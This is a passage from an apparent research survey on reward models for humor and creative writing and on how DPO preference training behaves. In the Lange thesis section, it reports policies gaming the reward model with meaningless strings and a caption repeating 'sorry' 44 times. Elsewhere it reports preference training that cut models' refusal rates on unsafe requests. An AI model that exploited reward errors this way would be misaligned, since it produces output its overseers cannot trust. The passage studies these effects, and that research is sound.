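Repeated ratings of the same pair can tell these cases apart if half the raters see only what the reward model receives and the other half also see the cartoon. If both groups agree strongly on the same version, the model had the information it needed and missed the edit. If only the raters who see the cartoon agree, the model lacks context. If raters disagree within both groups, opinion is divided. Asking the same people again a week later would show whether they have stable tastes or rated carelessly.

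Humicroedit has five ratings per text, which is too few for this. When opinion on two versions is split 60–40, at least four of five raters agree 42 percent of the time, and in a fifth of those cases they prefer the less popular version. With 20 raters, at least 17 agree on only 1.6 percent of pairs split 60–40, compared with 98 percent of pairs split 95–5.

Disagreement also matters less when the test uses the average of many votes instead of one person's choice. A reward model could in principle predict the majority every time, even if the majority is small.

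### A reward model for cartoon captions

In the master's thesis *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) trained language models to write cartoon captions and to make headlines funny by changing one word. The caption data come from a contest in which *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, readers submit captions, and the public rates them. The data cover 231 cartoons and about 1.4 million captions, with average ratings between 1 and 3.

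The reward model uses BLIP-2, a network that takes in both the cartoon and the caption. Lange left BLIP-2 unchanged and trained a small scoring layer on top of it, using pairs of captions for the same cartoon. Each caption had at least 50 votes, and he kept a pair only if the average ratings differed by at least 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. For a pair exactly at that threshold, chance would put the wrong caption ahead roughly 7 percent of the time, so differences of taste among voters should have caused few pairs to be mislabeled.

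On cartoons outside the training data, the reward model picked the higher-rated caption in 64.7 percent of pairs. It was much weaker at ranking all the captions for a cartoon, with a rank correlation of 0.129, which corresponds to ordering about 56 percent of random pairs correctly. However, many of those captions have nearly equal ratings and would be hard for any model to order.

Some errors came from features unrelated to humor. Many low-scoring captions contained an @ sign, usually followed by the author's name. When Lange removed the sign and the text after it from 642 captions, 70.5 percent scored higher. The average rise was 0.38, or about 0.7 standard deviations.

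Lange also examined the ten caption pairs on which the reward model's scores conflicted most with the voters' choices. One cartoon shows hunters camped on a mammoth's back. Voters preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", which makes sense only if the reader sees the hunters as skin parasites. The reward model gave it a score of −0.86 and gave 0.93 to "I prefer it to the spray", a joke that would suit many cartoons about skin. In five of the ten pairs, the model scored a generic caption like this higher than one that depended on a detail of the drawing. Lange attributes three of the other conflicts to differences in taste.

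The reward model received the drawings, so missing images can't explain these errors. It may have failed to recognize the relevant detail or lacked the knowledge to connect it to the caption. These captions differ in nearly every word, so the results don't show how the model responds to small edits.

### Three training methods, one plateau

The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that received a written description of each cartoon. Lange first fine-tuned it on 69,581 captions from the top tenth for each cartoon, then trained it further with GRPO. The reward combined the reward model's humor score with a measure called CoVO, which estimates relevance and surprise. The relevance part is higher when the fine-tuned model can more easily recover the cartoon's description from the caption, and the surprise part is higher when the caption is less probable given the description.

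GRPO hardly changed the policy. The average humor score was 0.847 before GRPO and 0.848 after it, and versions trained with different mixtures of rewards often wrote identical captions. Removing the KL penalty made no difference, and neither did sampling 16 or 32 captions per group instead of 8.

The training code seemed to work, since the reward rose by 26 percent in 500 steps when Lange rewarded captions only for reaching a minimum length. Making the updates 100 times larger raised the humor score from 0.846 to 1.093, but the policy then wrote the same meaningless string for all 44 validation cartoons. Another run ended with a caption that repeated "sorry" 44 times, which the reward model scored above ordinary captions. The policy avoided exploiting these errors in the reward model only while its updates were very small.

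Lange tried to correct them by adding meaningless captions with a score of zero to the reward model's training data. The retrained model learned to recognize the artificial examples, but it became much less accurate on real captions and still preferred the repeated "sorry".

Other algorithms did no better. With PPO, the humor score peaked after 50 steps and had fallen below its starting level by step 350. In each round of iterative DPO, the policy wrote 50 captions per cartoon, and Lange paired the 12 that had the highest combined reward with the 12 that had the lowest. The first round raised the combined reward slightly, mostly through CoVO, but the gain disappeared in later rounds. In those rounds, the policy drifted toward very wordy captions or a jumble of languages at some sampling settings, though its captions looked normal at the setting used for evaluation.

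Only the surprise part of CoVO distinguished human captions from generated ones. The human captions were much less probable, but both sets had the same average relevance score (−2.37). Training for surprise didn't make the policy funnier, which is understandable, since most improbable captions aren't jokes.

### What people preferred

The reward model scored the fine-tuned policy's captions above human ones in 60.0 percent of comparisons before any reinforcement learning and in 60.5 percent after GRPO with the mixed reward, so GRPO didn't create this preference.

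Lange then asked people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons: a human caption, one from the fine-tuned policy and one from the policy after GRPO. Forty-six people gave usable answers, for a total of 920 rankings.

| Source of caption | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.4% | 12.6% | 1.46 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 18.9% | 41.9% | 2.23 |
| Policy after GRPO | 14.7% | 45.4% | 2.31 |

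People placed the human caption above the fine-tuned policy's in 74.9 percent of rankings and above the GRPO policy's in 78.9 percent. They placed the fine-tuned policy's caption above the GRPO policy's in 51.8 percent, which is consistent with no difference. The 920 rankings cover only 20 captions from each source, so GRPO could still have a small effect in either direction.

Part of the gap between the reward model and the participants may come from the participants seeing stronger human captions. The human captions in the ranking study came from the top tenth for each cartoon. The reward model's comparisons used 30 human captions per cartoon from the test data, apparently not selected for quality, and the average contest entry isn't very funny.

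Participants agreed much more about some cartoons than others. On the 13 cartoons with the most agreement, they preferred the human caption to the GRPO policy's caption 87 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent on the other seven. The grouping itself produces part of this difference, because a strong shared preference for one caption counts as agreement.

Lange suspects that some of the disagreement reflects missing knowledge. One cartoon about a rocket vehicle had the human caption "The turnoff to the Salt Lake is in Utah. This is Kansas." A reader who doesn't know that people test very fast vehicles on salt flats may find it no better than the generated captions, which were ordinary jokes about GPS directions. The study didn't test this, which would require explaining the reference to half the participants and checking whether they then agreed more.

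### Other explanations for the plateau

Lange concludes that the reward limited the results, not the optimizer. The meaningless captions that scored highly are strong evidence for this, because they show that optimizing the reward without constraints would move a policy away from humor. They don't show that this policy would have succeeded with a better reward.

Alternatively, the models may have been too small. The study tested generators from only one model family, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. Size alone may not explain the reward model's weakness, though. Lange notes that the researchers who introduced the caption dataset reached only 67 percent when they used GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model, as the judge.

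The policy also worked from a description that left out details of the drawing. To test whether this mattered, Lange trained a 2-billion-parameter generator that took the cartoon images as input. Its training reward fell by 18 percent, and it increasingly repeated the same captions. But this generator was also smaller, and its reward contained only relevance and surprise, without the humor score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using the images.

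Fine-tuning on the best captions may also have left little room to improve the reward model's score. Participants still ranked the human caption first two-thirds of the time, so by their judgment there was plenty of room for improvement.

### One-word headline edits

The half of the thesis on headlines tests small edits directly, using Humicroedit and a similar dataset. The reward model, built on a 139-million-parameter language model, mostly memorized its training data. It chose the funnier of two edits in 97.3 percent of training pairs but only 56.8 percent of validation pairs.

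These labels are much noisier than those for the captions. Most headlines had only one edited version, which left few pairs to learn from, so Lange kept even pairs with small differences in rating. Suppose individual ratings of a headline have a standard deviation of 0.9 and two edits truly differ by 0.3 points. With five ratings each, the better edit has the higher average only about 70 percent of the time. Disagreement among raters could therefore explain much of the low accuracy.

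It probably doesn't explain all of it. The best team in the original Humicroedit contest used a very large ensemble of language models and ranked pairs of edits with 67.4 percent accuracy on the contest's own test set.

The reward model's worst errors suggest that it detected the new word but not whether the word made a joke. In a headline about migration shaping Florida politics, one editor replaced "Florida" with "tree". People rated the edit 0.4 out of 3, but the reward model predicted 2.94. Another edit replaced "Coke" with "comb" in a headline about Donald Trump pressing a button to have a butler bring him a Coke. People rated it 2.6, presumably because they thought of Trump's hair, but the reward model predicted 0.23. Lange describes the pattern as detecting incongruity without its resolution, which is the second reading that makes an odd word fit. He drew it from the 25 largest errors,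 so it may not describe typical ones.

This failure combines sharpness and missing context because a single word determines whether the headline is funny, but only for a reader who knows the running joke. The policy learned to repeat that joke habitually. Every trained version changed "attack" to "toupee" in a headline about German police averting a terrorist attack, and the reward model scored the result highly.

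The policy trained by GRPO with the humor score alone chose the same replacement word as the fine-tuned policy in 78 percent of headlines. Adding CoVO, which includes a reward for surprise, changed more of the words but made them more repetitive. The share of distinct words among replacements was 22.6 percent for the fine-tuned policy, 21.9 percent after GRPO with the humor score alone and 20.5 percent with CoVO added. A few words were improbable in many headlines, so the policy could earn the surprise reward by reusing them.

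### How the choice of pairs changes the result

Results from two creative writing benchmarks seem to conflict on how well reward models judge writing. On WritingPreferenceBench, introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models acting as judges averaged 53.9 percent and reward models averaged 58.2 percent. Reward models trained in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reached 78 percent. Both benchmarks compare whole texts, so neither measures sensitivity to small edits.

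| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Written by 20 language models, in English and Chinese | Stories by people on a Reddit forum |
| Test pairs | 1,800 | 2,480 |
| Source of preference | Three trained annotators | Upvotes |
| Main filters | No serious errors, a rating gap of at least 1 point, no large length difference | An upvote gap of at least 25 percent, balanced lengths |
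| Reward models | Trained elsewhere | Trained on 43,827 similar pairs |

The last row explains part of the gap. The LitBench reward models were trained on data from the same forum as the test, while the models on WritingPreferenceBench were trained on other kinds of data. But judges without special training also did much better on LitBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0 percent there and 49.3 percent on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70.0 and 56.6 percent. Since the models are the same, the difference must come from the pairs, the labels or the prompts. Fein and colleagues had tested several prompts and kept the best one for each model family.

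The pairs on WritingPreferenceBench are probably closer in quality than the pairs of Reddit stories. An automatic filter removed about 15 percent of responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. In the remaining English pairs, annotators typically called one text creative and the other competent but predictable. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their Reddit pairs and found many of the losing stories dry or confusing, though seldom ungrammatical.

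LitBench also has more reliable evidence of what a large group prefers. Every story has at least 10 upvotes, and the preferred story in each pair appeared later, so it can't have won just by being visible for longer. WritingPreferenceBench requires two of three annotators to agree on the better text, which always happens unless some of them call it a tie. If 60 percent of qualified readers would prefer one text, a majority of three chooses it only 65 percent of the time. The required rating gap should remove some of these doubtful pairs, but the benchmark doesn't report how often a fourth annotator would agree.

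How pairs are selected also matters for training. Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on 395,000 pairs without controlling for when the stories appeared, and its accuracy leveled off at 65 percent. A model trained on over a million pairs, controlled for timing but not for length, leveled off at 70 percent and usually preferred the longer story. Both training sets were many times larger than the final one, which gave better results.

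Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model, which had 78 percent accuracy on Reddit stories, on stories written by two GPT models. They used it to choose the best and worst story for each prompt, then asked 46 people to compare the two. People chose the story it rated best 57 percent of the time and the one it rated worst 41 percent, only a modest advantage even between these extremes.

### Reasoning and newer judges

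Ying and colleagues suggest that reward models need to reason before judging, because one that did so scored 81.8 percent in English. That model was the best of three, which averaged about 65 percent across both languages, and another reasoning model of the same size scored only 56.8 percent in English. Ordinary reward models averaged 52.7 percent, although two of the four have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which may be an error in the table. The 81.8 percent score still shows that the English preferences follow some learnable pattern.

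Reasoning had the opposite effect on LitBench, where a reward model trained to write out its reasons scored 72 percent and one that answered directly scored 78 percent. Whether reasoning helps evidently depends on what it contains and how the model learned it.

More recent judges are only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Accuracy averaged about 58 percent and ranged from 51.1 to 63.9 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7 percent with a simple prompt and 57.2 percent with written criteria. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these judges.

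Chen and colleagues also showed the judges each pair in both orders. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on 10.6 percent of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46.0 percent and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7 percent. A judge that picks whichever text comes first is right in one of the two orders, so these pairs pull its average toward 50 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62.0 percent of pairs and scored 58.4 percent overall. Assuming it always answered and never declared a tie, it was right on about 72 percent of the pairs where it was consistent. Some of the low accuracy on this benchmark therefore comes from inconsistent judges, not from disagreement among people or missing context.

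### Training a model to explain the joke

Lange's thesis ends by recommending data that explain why a caption is funny. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained models on such explanations. They first used discussions and guides by people who write captions, then worked examples that describe the scene, identify what is odd about it and explain how a caption makes sense of the oddity. Finally, they used GRPO to reward choosing the right caption, with extra credit for explanations that mentioned relevant details of the drawing and followed the style of expert captionists.

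The table shows how often each judge chose the caption that the public had ranked higher.

| Judge | Standard pairs | Top 10 against about 1,000th | 30th–39th against 300th–309th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B before training | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| The same model after training | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| o3 | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Non-experts | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| One expert captionist | 100% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

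Training raised accuracy on standard pairs by 20.5 points. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning without this training hardly helped. On standard pairs, such a prompt raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 55.1 to 55.3 percent, while the full training raised it to 64.4 percent.

Disagreement lowers the scores in the last column. Individual non-experts matched the public ranking only 52.3 percent of the time, and the expert matched it less often than chance. The expert's perfect score on standard pairs suggests a difference in taste rather than a lack of skill, since those pairs come from captions that the magazine's editors chose as finalists. A model that judged exactly like the expert would score badly on the closely ranked captions.

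All these pairs contain two different jokes, so the gains don't show greater sensitivity to single words. Vural and colleagues also didn't use the trained model as a reward for writing captions. Lange's reward model also preferred human winners fairly often, until a policy began to exploit its errors.

Explanations can also guide the writing itself. Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Wings of Imagination*, prompt language models to find a conflict in a cartoon, follow associations from it and then write a caption. For a cartoon of a meeting with gigantic coffee cups, the chain from coffee to milk to cow led to "HR says we can expense a cow now". They report an average improvement of about 7 percent over other methods. The approach tests whole captions and has no reward model to exploit.

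### Repetition in generated poems

There is little evidence about preferences in poetry. On the English poems in WritingPreferenceBench, reward models scored between 36 and 92 percent. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests there are only about 25 pairs. With so few, a model that guesses could score 30 or 70 percent.

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) measured how often models repeat themselves, which a program can count. They had 16 open-weight models write 1.13 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. The Ministral models opened 16.8 percent of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

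Each model rhymed thousands of different words, but the most common 1 percent of its rhyming pairs made up between 31 and 50 percent of all its rhymes. In 1,442 published poems by people, the figure was 12 percent. Part of this difference comes from the size of the collections, because the most common 1 percent of pairs tends to cover a larger share of a larger collection.

The study doesn't test edits or preferences, and it includes only post-trained models, so it can't show whether learning from feedback caused the repetition. But it does identify a problem for any reward model that scores one poem at a time. A reader who sees "in twilight's hush" once may like it, and replacing it might not improve that poem. Someone who has read a hundred poems by the same model would probably prefer the replacement, but a reward model would need to see the other poems too to learn that preference.

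## Learning from a fixed set of preference pairs

Offline direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a reward model or exact checker to score new outputs during training. Those pairs are therefore the policy's only source for learning which small edits sharply change quality.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They started from the exact solution of RLHF's KL-penalized objective, in which the odds of output A against output B are exp((r(A) − r(B))/β) times their odds under the starting model π₀. Taking logarithms and solving for the rewards gives

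r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)),

where every probability is for the same prompt. The quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the implicit reward of an output y. It is positive if training has made the output more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. Putting the difference in implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ),

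where σ is the logistic function. This is the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities supplying the scores.

Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the correct price loop and halves the probability of the faulty one. Their implicit rewards are then 0.35 and −0.35. The predicted chance that the correct loop is preferred rises from 50 to 67 percent, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

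### Why shared tokens cancel

The logarithm of an output's probability is a sum with one term for each token. If two outputs first differ at token k, all earlier tokens have the same context and the same probability in both, so their terms cancel:

log π(A) − log π(B) = Σ from t = k of [ log π(aₜ | x, a before t) − log π(bₜ | x, b before t) ].

The two price programs are identical up to `range(len(prices)`, after which the correct one has a closing bracket and the faulty one has a minus sign. DPO raises the score of the bracket at that point and lowers that of the minus sign. Two programs sampled separately usually diverge much sooner, and DPO then spreads the comparison over every later choice of name, comment and layout. The main argument for training on near-miss pairs is that they avoid this.

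The same cancellation can leave little difference to learn from. In *TPO*, Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) train models on branching trees of solutions to math problems, and they worry that long shared beginnings make the reward gap too small for the model to detect. Their method compares solutions step by step and multiplies each step's gap by one plus the cosine similarity of the two steps. The steps x³ < x² and x³ > x² have nearly the same wording, so their gap would count almost double. Removing this weighting lowered average accuracy on four math benchmarks by only 0.43 points for one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.25 for another.

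Even identical tokens after the first difference don't cancel, because their contexts differ. Suppose the policy gives the next shared token a probability of 99 percent after the correct loop and 95 percent after the faulty one. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so DPO pushes it up by 0.01 after the correct loop and down by 0.05 after the faulty one. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the net push is −0.04 in both, and the token becomes less probable even in the correct program.

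These small losses add up. If the probability of the correct bracket rises from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent, the log probability of the correct program rises by 0.51. If fifty later tokens each become 2 percent less probable, the program's log probability falls by 1.01. The correct bracket is now more probable, but the correct program is about 40 percent less probable.

### When the preferred output becomes less probable

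Likelihood displacement occurs when preference training lowers the probability of the preferred output and shifts that probability to other outputs. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on how training changes the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the loss for a starting model that gives the preferred output a probability of 40 percent and the rejected output 10 percent. The two trained policies below have exactly the same loss from that starting point.

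| | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| One trained policy | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Another trained policy | 4% | 0.25% | 95.75% |

The DPO loss can approach its minimum if the rejected output's probability goes to zero, almost regardless of what happens to the preferred output's. A policy's accuracy at ranking pairs therefore doesn't show that it writes better outputs, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) also prove in *Preference learning made easy* that a lower DPO loss need not bring a higher win rate, which is how often people prefer the policy's outputs to another model's.

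In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measure how large displacement can get with very simple data. They asked three models to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. After a round of supervised training on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

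| Model | Pair | Preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Another form of "no" | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Other forms of "no" | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" | None notable |
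| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other forms of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

A shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. But when the two tokens in the preference pair had similar meanings, much of the probability often shifted to a token with the opposite meaning.

Training a model to prefer No over Never can raise the score of Yes and lower the score of No. A token's score is the inner product of its stored vector with the hidden representation, the network's internal summary of the context. Training on No over Never moves the hidden representation in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Suppose those two vectors differ in only one coordinate, which is −1 for No, −2 for Never and 1 for Yes. The difference in that coordinate is 1, so training raises that coordinate of the hidden representation. If it rises by 2, the score of Yes rises by 2, that of No falls by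 2 and that of Never falls by 4.

If No, Never and Yes started at 85, 5 and 10 percent, they end at about 13, 0.1 and 86 percent. No has gained much relative to Never, as the loss requires, but Yes is now the most probable. The example leaves out changes to the token vectors themselves, which increase No's probability. Razin and colleagues account for both effects and prove that the preferred token loses more probability when its vector has a larger inner product with the rejected token's vector, and when the vectors of other probable tokens point in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one.

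### The CHES score

For longer outputs, displacement also depends on the hidden representations at each position. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S₊ be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred output, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected output. Then

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊.

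A higher score predicts more displacement. Suppose each sum has only two coordinates and S₊ is (3, 1). A near miss with S₋ = (3, 1.2) scores 10.2 − 10 = 0.2. An unrelated answer with S₋ = (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. But an unrelated answer twice as long, with S₋ = (2, 6), scores 12 − 10 = 2, higher than the near miss. Length raises the score because hidden representations in current models nearly always have positive inner products. A length-normalized version of the score corrects for this and should rank most near-miss pairs near the top.

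To test the CHES score, the team used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large collection of compared answers, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The preferred answers always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and they gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Ranking the pairs by edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a cause of displacement, barely predicted these changes.

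### Training a model to refuse

The most serious example of displacement comes from an attempt to make models safer. Razin and colleagues gave two chat models a set of unsafe requests and had each model write two answers per request. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The team then trained each model on its own pairs.

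Training reduced Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on these requests from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals, so training mostly made one refusal more likely and a similar one less likely, and probability shifted to answers that complied.

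Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again above that. Adding supervised training on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

Filtering did little harm here because the discarded pairs contained little useful information. When both answers were refusals, it hardly mattered which one won, and choosing the winner at random gave similar results. A near-miss pair can have an equally high CHES score but a clear winner, and filtering it out would remove the evidence about the decisive edit.

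### Keeping similar pairs in the training data

Two recent papers question whether developers should discard such pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that a pair can hold useful local information even when it is unsuitable for a loss like DPO's. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and orders the training examples by difficulty. In its tests on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model, this worked better than two common changes to the DPO loss meant to prevent displacement.

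Cho and colleagues analyze why those two changes can fall short. The first adds supervised training on the preferred output. With typical settings, the supervised part pushes that output's probability up at least ten times as hard as the DPO part does, so the policy mostly learns to imitate. For a near-miss pair, most of that push goes to tokens that the rejected output also contains. The second change, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty if the preferred output becomes less probable than it was under the starting model. Training can still bring the loss close to its minimum by driving the rejected output's probability toward zero.

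Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected output's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities, so pushing the current probability toward zero can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. For a single pair, the preferred output provably keeps at least a fixed share of its starting probability as long as the loss keeps falling. With an equal mixture, that share is half. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also weakens the push against the rejected output, while *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the objective measures distance from the starting model.

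### CLAIR and anchored preference optimization

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the two outputs in a pair should be more alike, because irrelevant differences obscure the reason for the preference. In their method, CLAIR, the policy writes an answer and a stronger model revises it as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred output. In one example, the policy wrote that two of the five restaurants listed in a table were in Paris, and the revision corrected this to three.

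The team also introduced anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of losses that control whether each output's probability rises or falls. With r for the implicit reward, the version called APO-zero minimizes

−σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected)),

which pushes the preferred output up and the rejected one down. Another version, APO-down, pushes both down and the rejected one further. It suits data in which even the preferred outputs are worse than what the policy already writes.

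APO-zero can also counteract displacement on shared tokens. It pushes the preferred output's probability up and the rejected output's down, and weights each push by σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), where r is that output's implicit reward. This weight is largest when r is 0. Suppose both outputs have become less probable, with implicit rewards of −0.5 for the preferred one and −1.5 for the rejected one. The upward push has a weight of 0.235 and the downward push 0.149, so the tokens they share become more probable again. DPO doesn't restore those tokens because its two weights are always equal.

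D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The original model scored 41.45 percent on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the change from that score for the best of 18 checkpoints.

| How the pairs were made | Average edit distance, characters | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
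| GPT-4 Turbo revised the policy's answer (CLAIR) | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| A judge compared two answers by the policy | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| A judge compared two answers by other models | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new preferred answer | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The first and last rows are the clearest evidence for revision. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers in both, so its greater ability can't explain why one dataset improved the policy by 7.65 points and the other made it worse.

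CLAIR's lead over the other methods is less certain. On a later version of the benchmark, its best result was +5.95, compared with +5.35 for pairs of the policy's own answers. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, those pairs did better (+7.63, against +5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero).

### Which pairs count as similar

The refusal experiment and CLAIR involve different kinds of similarity, though they seem to support opposite advice. *DCRM* (2025) distinguishes three measures of how the responses in a pair differ: edit distance, difference in log probability under the starting model, and difference in reward. CHES is a fourth measure, based on hidden representations.

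| Pair | Difference in text | Hidden representations | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two refusals of one request | Two separate samples | Similar | Usually little |
| An answer and its CLAIR revision | About 1,100 characters | Not measured | Can be large |
| The two price loops | Two tokens | Probably very similar | Decisive |

Two refusals have similar representations, which creates a risk of displacement, and similar quality, which leaves little to gain. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has no learning signal when the preferred and rejected outputs come from nearly the same distribution, and a pair of refusals is close to that case. The price loops carry a strong signal at one token, but probably also a high risk of displacement.

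CLAIR's pairs differ by only 150 fewer characters on average than two separate samples from the policy, so they are not near misses in this sense. CLAIR's comparison data from other models came from UltraFeedback, where paired answers differed by about 1,200 characters on average. This limits what the CHES study shows about edit distance, because ranking those pairs by edit distance mostly compares large differences with even larger ones. It can't show whether one-token edits cause displacement.

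The writer of the revision matters too. A stronger model's revision usually has low probability under the policy, while the rejected answer has high probability because the policy wrote it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the rejected answers often remained more probable than the revisions even after training on CLAIR pairs. If the revision only repaired one token in the policy's own program, the difference in probability would be much smaller.

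The choice of loss explains much of the remaining conflict. With plain DPO, CLAIR improved the June score by only 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for the policy's own pairs, as expected if DPO handles similar outputs badly. With APO-zero, CLAIR did better than the policy's own pairs. But on the later version of the benchmark, DPO did about equally well with both datasets (+5.05 and +5.20), so the benefit of changing the loss may depend on the questions.

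None of these experiments trains on one-token edits. The closest work is *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), in which an editor replaces only the span where a model's reasoning fails and the model trains on the replacement. The paper also gives a DPO version that compares the replacement with the original span. This loss would exclude the text after the edit and so remove the small downward pushes that make a correct program less probable. The paper leaves comparing the two losses to future work.

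### Rejected answers of middling quality

The quality of the rejected output also affects how well DPO works. Liao and colleagues paired correct solutions to math problems with incorrect ones. ChatGPT had scored the incorrect solutions from −100 to 100, using a correct solution as a reference. They made four sets of incorrect solutions, with average scores of 7.4, 56.3, 75.4 and 86.4, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. Accuracy on two benchmarks was highest with rejected solutions of middling quality. They suggest that very bad solutions are too different from correct ones for the model to learn much from, and that nearly correct ones are too similar for DPO to learn from.

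This is weak evidence against using near misses as rejected outputs. The scores within each set varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50.9 in the set that averaged 56.3. A high score also means that ChatGPT found much of the solution right, which doesn't imply that one small edit would repair it. Some of the highest-scoring solutions may even have been good, with ChatGPT's score more accurate than the label, since a correct argument can end with a slip in copying the answer.

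### Explicit and implicit reward models

On RM-Bench, policies trained with DPO scored outputs more accurately than ordinary reward models trained on the same comparisons. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) find in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this advantage depends on the test. They use "implicit reward model" for a policy that scores outputs by their implicit rewards, and "explicit reward model" for an ordinary reward model.

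They first trained explicit and implicit models on prompts that ask for agreement with a statement. The preferred responses were sentences such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were sentences such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of model ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100 percent, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2 percent.

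An accuracy far below 50 percent means that training reversed the implicit models' preference. Raising the probability of "yes" in an implicit model lowers the probability of other words that fit the same place, including "certainly". An explicit model adjusts its score through the hidden representation, which is similar for both words, so raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

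The team then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
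| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Explicit models did better than implicit ones on ordinary, paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit models did equally well or better when the subject changed to math or code. When the models were trained on math instead, the implicit ones also did better on code, scoring 74.0 percent compared with 60.4 percent for the explicit ones.

The code result is especially relevant to small edits because RewardBench's code pairs set a correct program against a version with an inserted bug. Both kinds of model gave the two programs in a pair unusually similar scores. Explicit models' scores differed by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 on UltraFeedback, yet they ranked three-quarters of the pairs correctly. Implicit models had even smaller gaps but ranked more pairs correctly. Their reliance on individual tokens makes them over-sensitive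 to paraphrase, but it may help when one token decides whether a program works. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the switch to code could also favor them.

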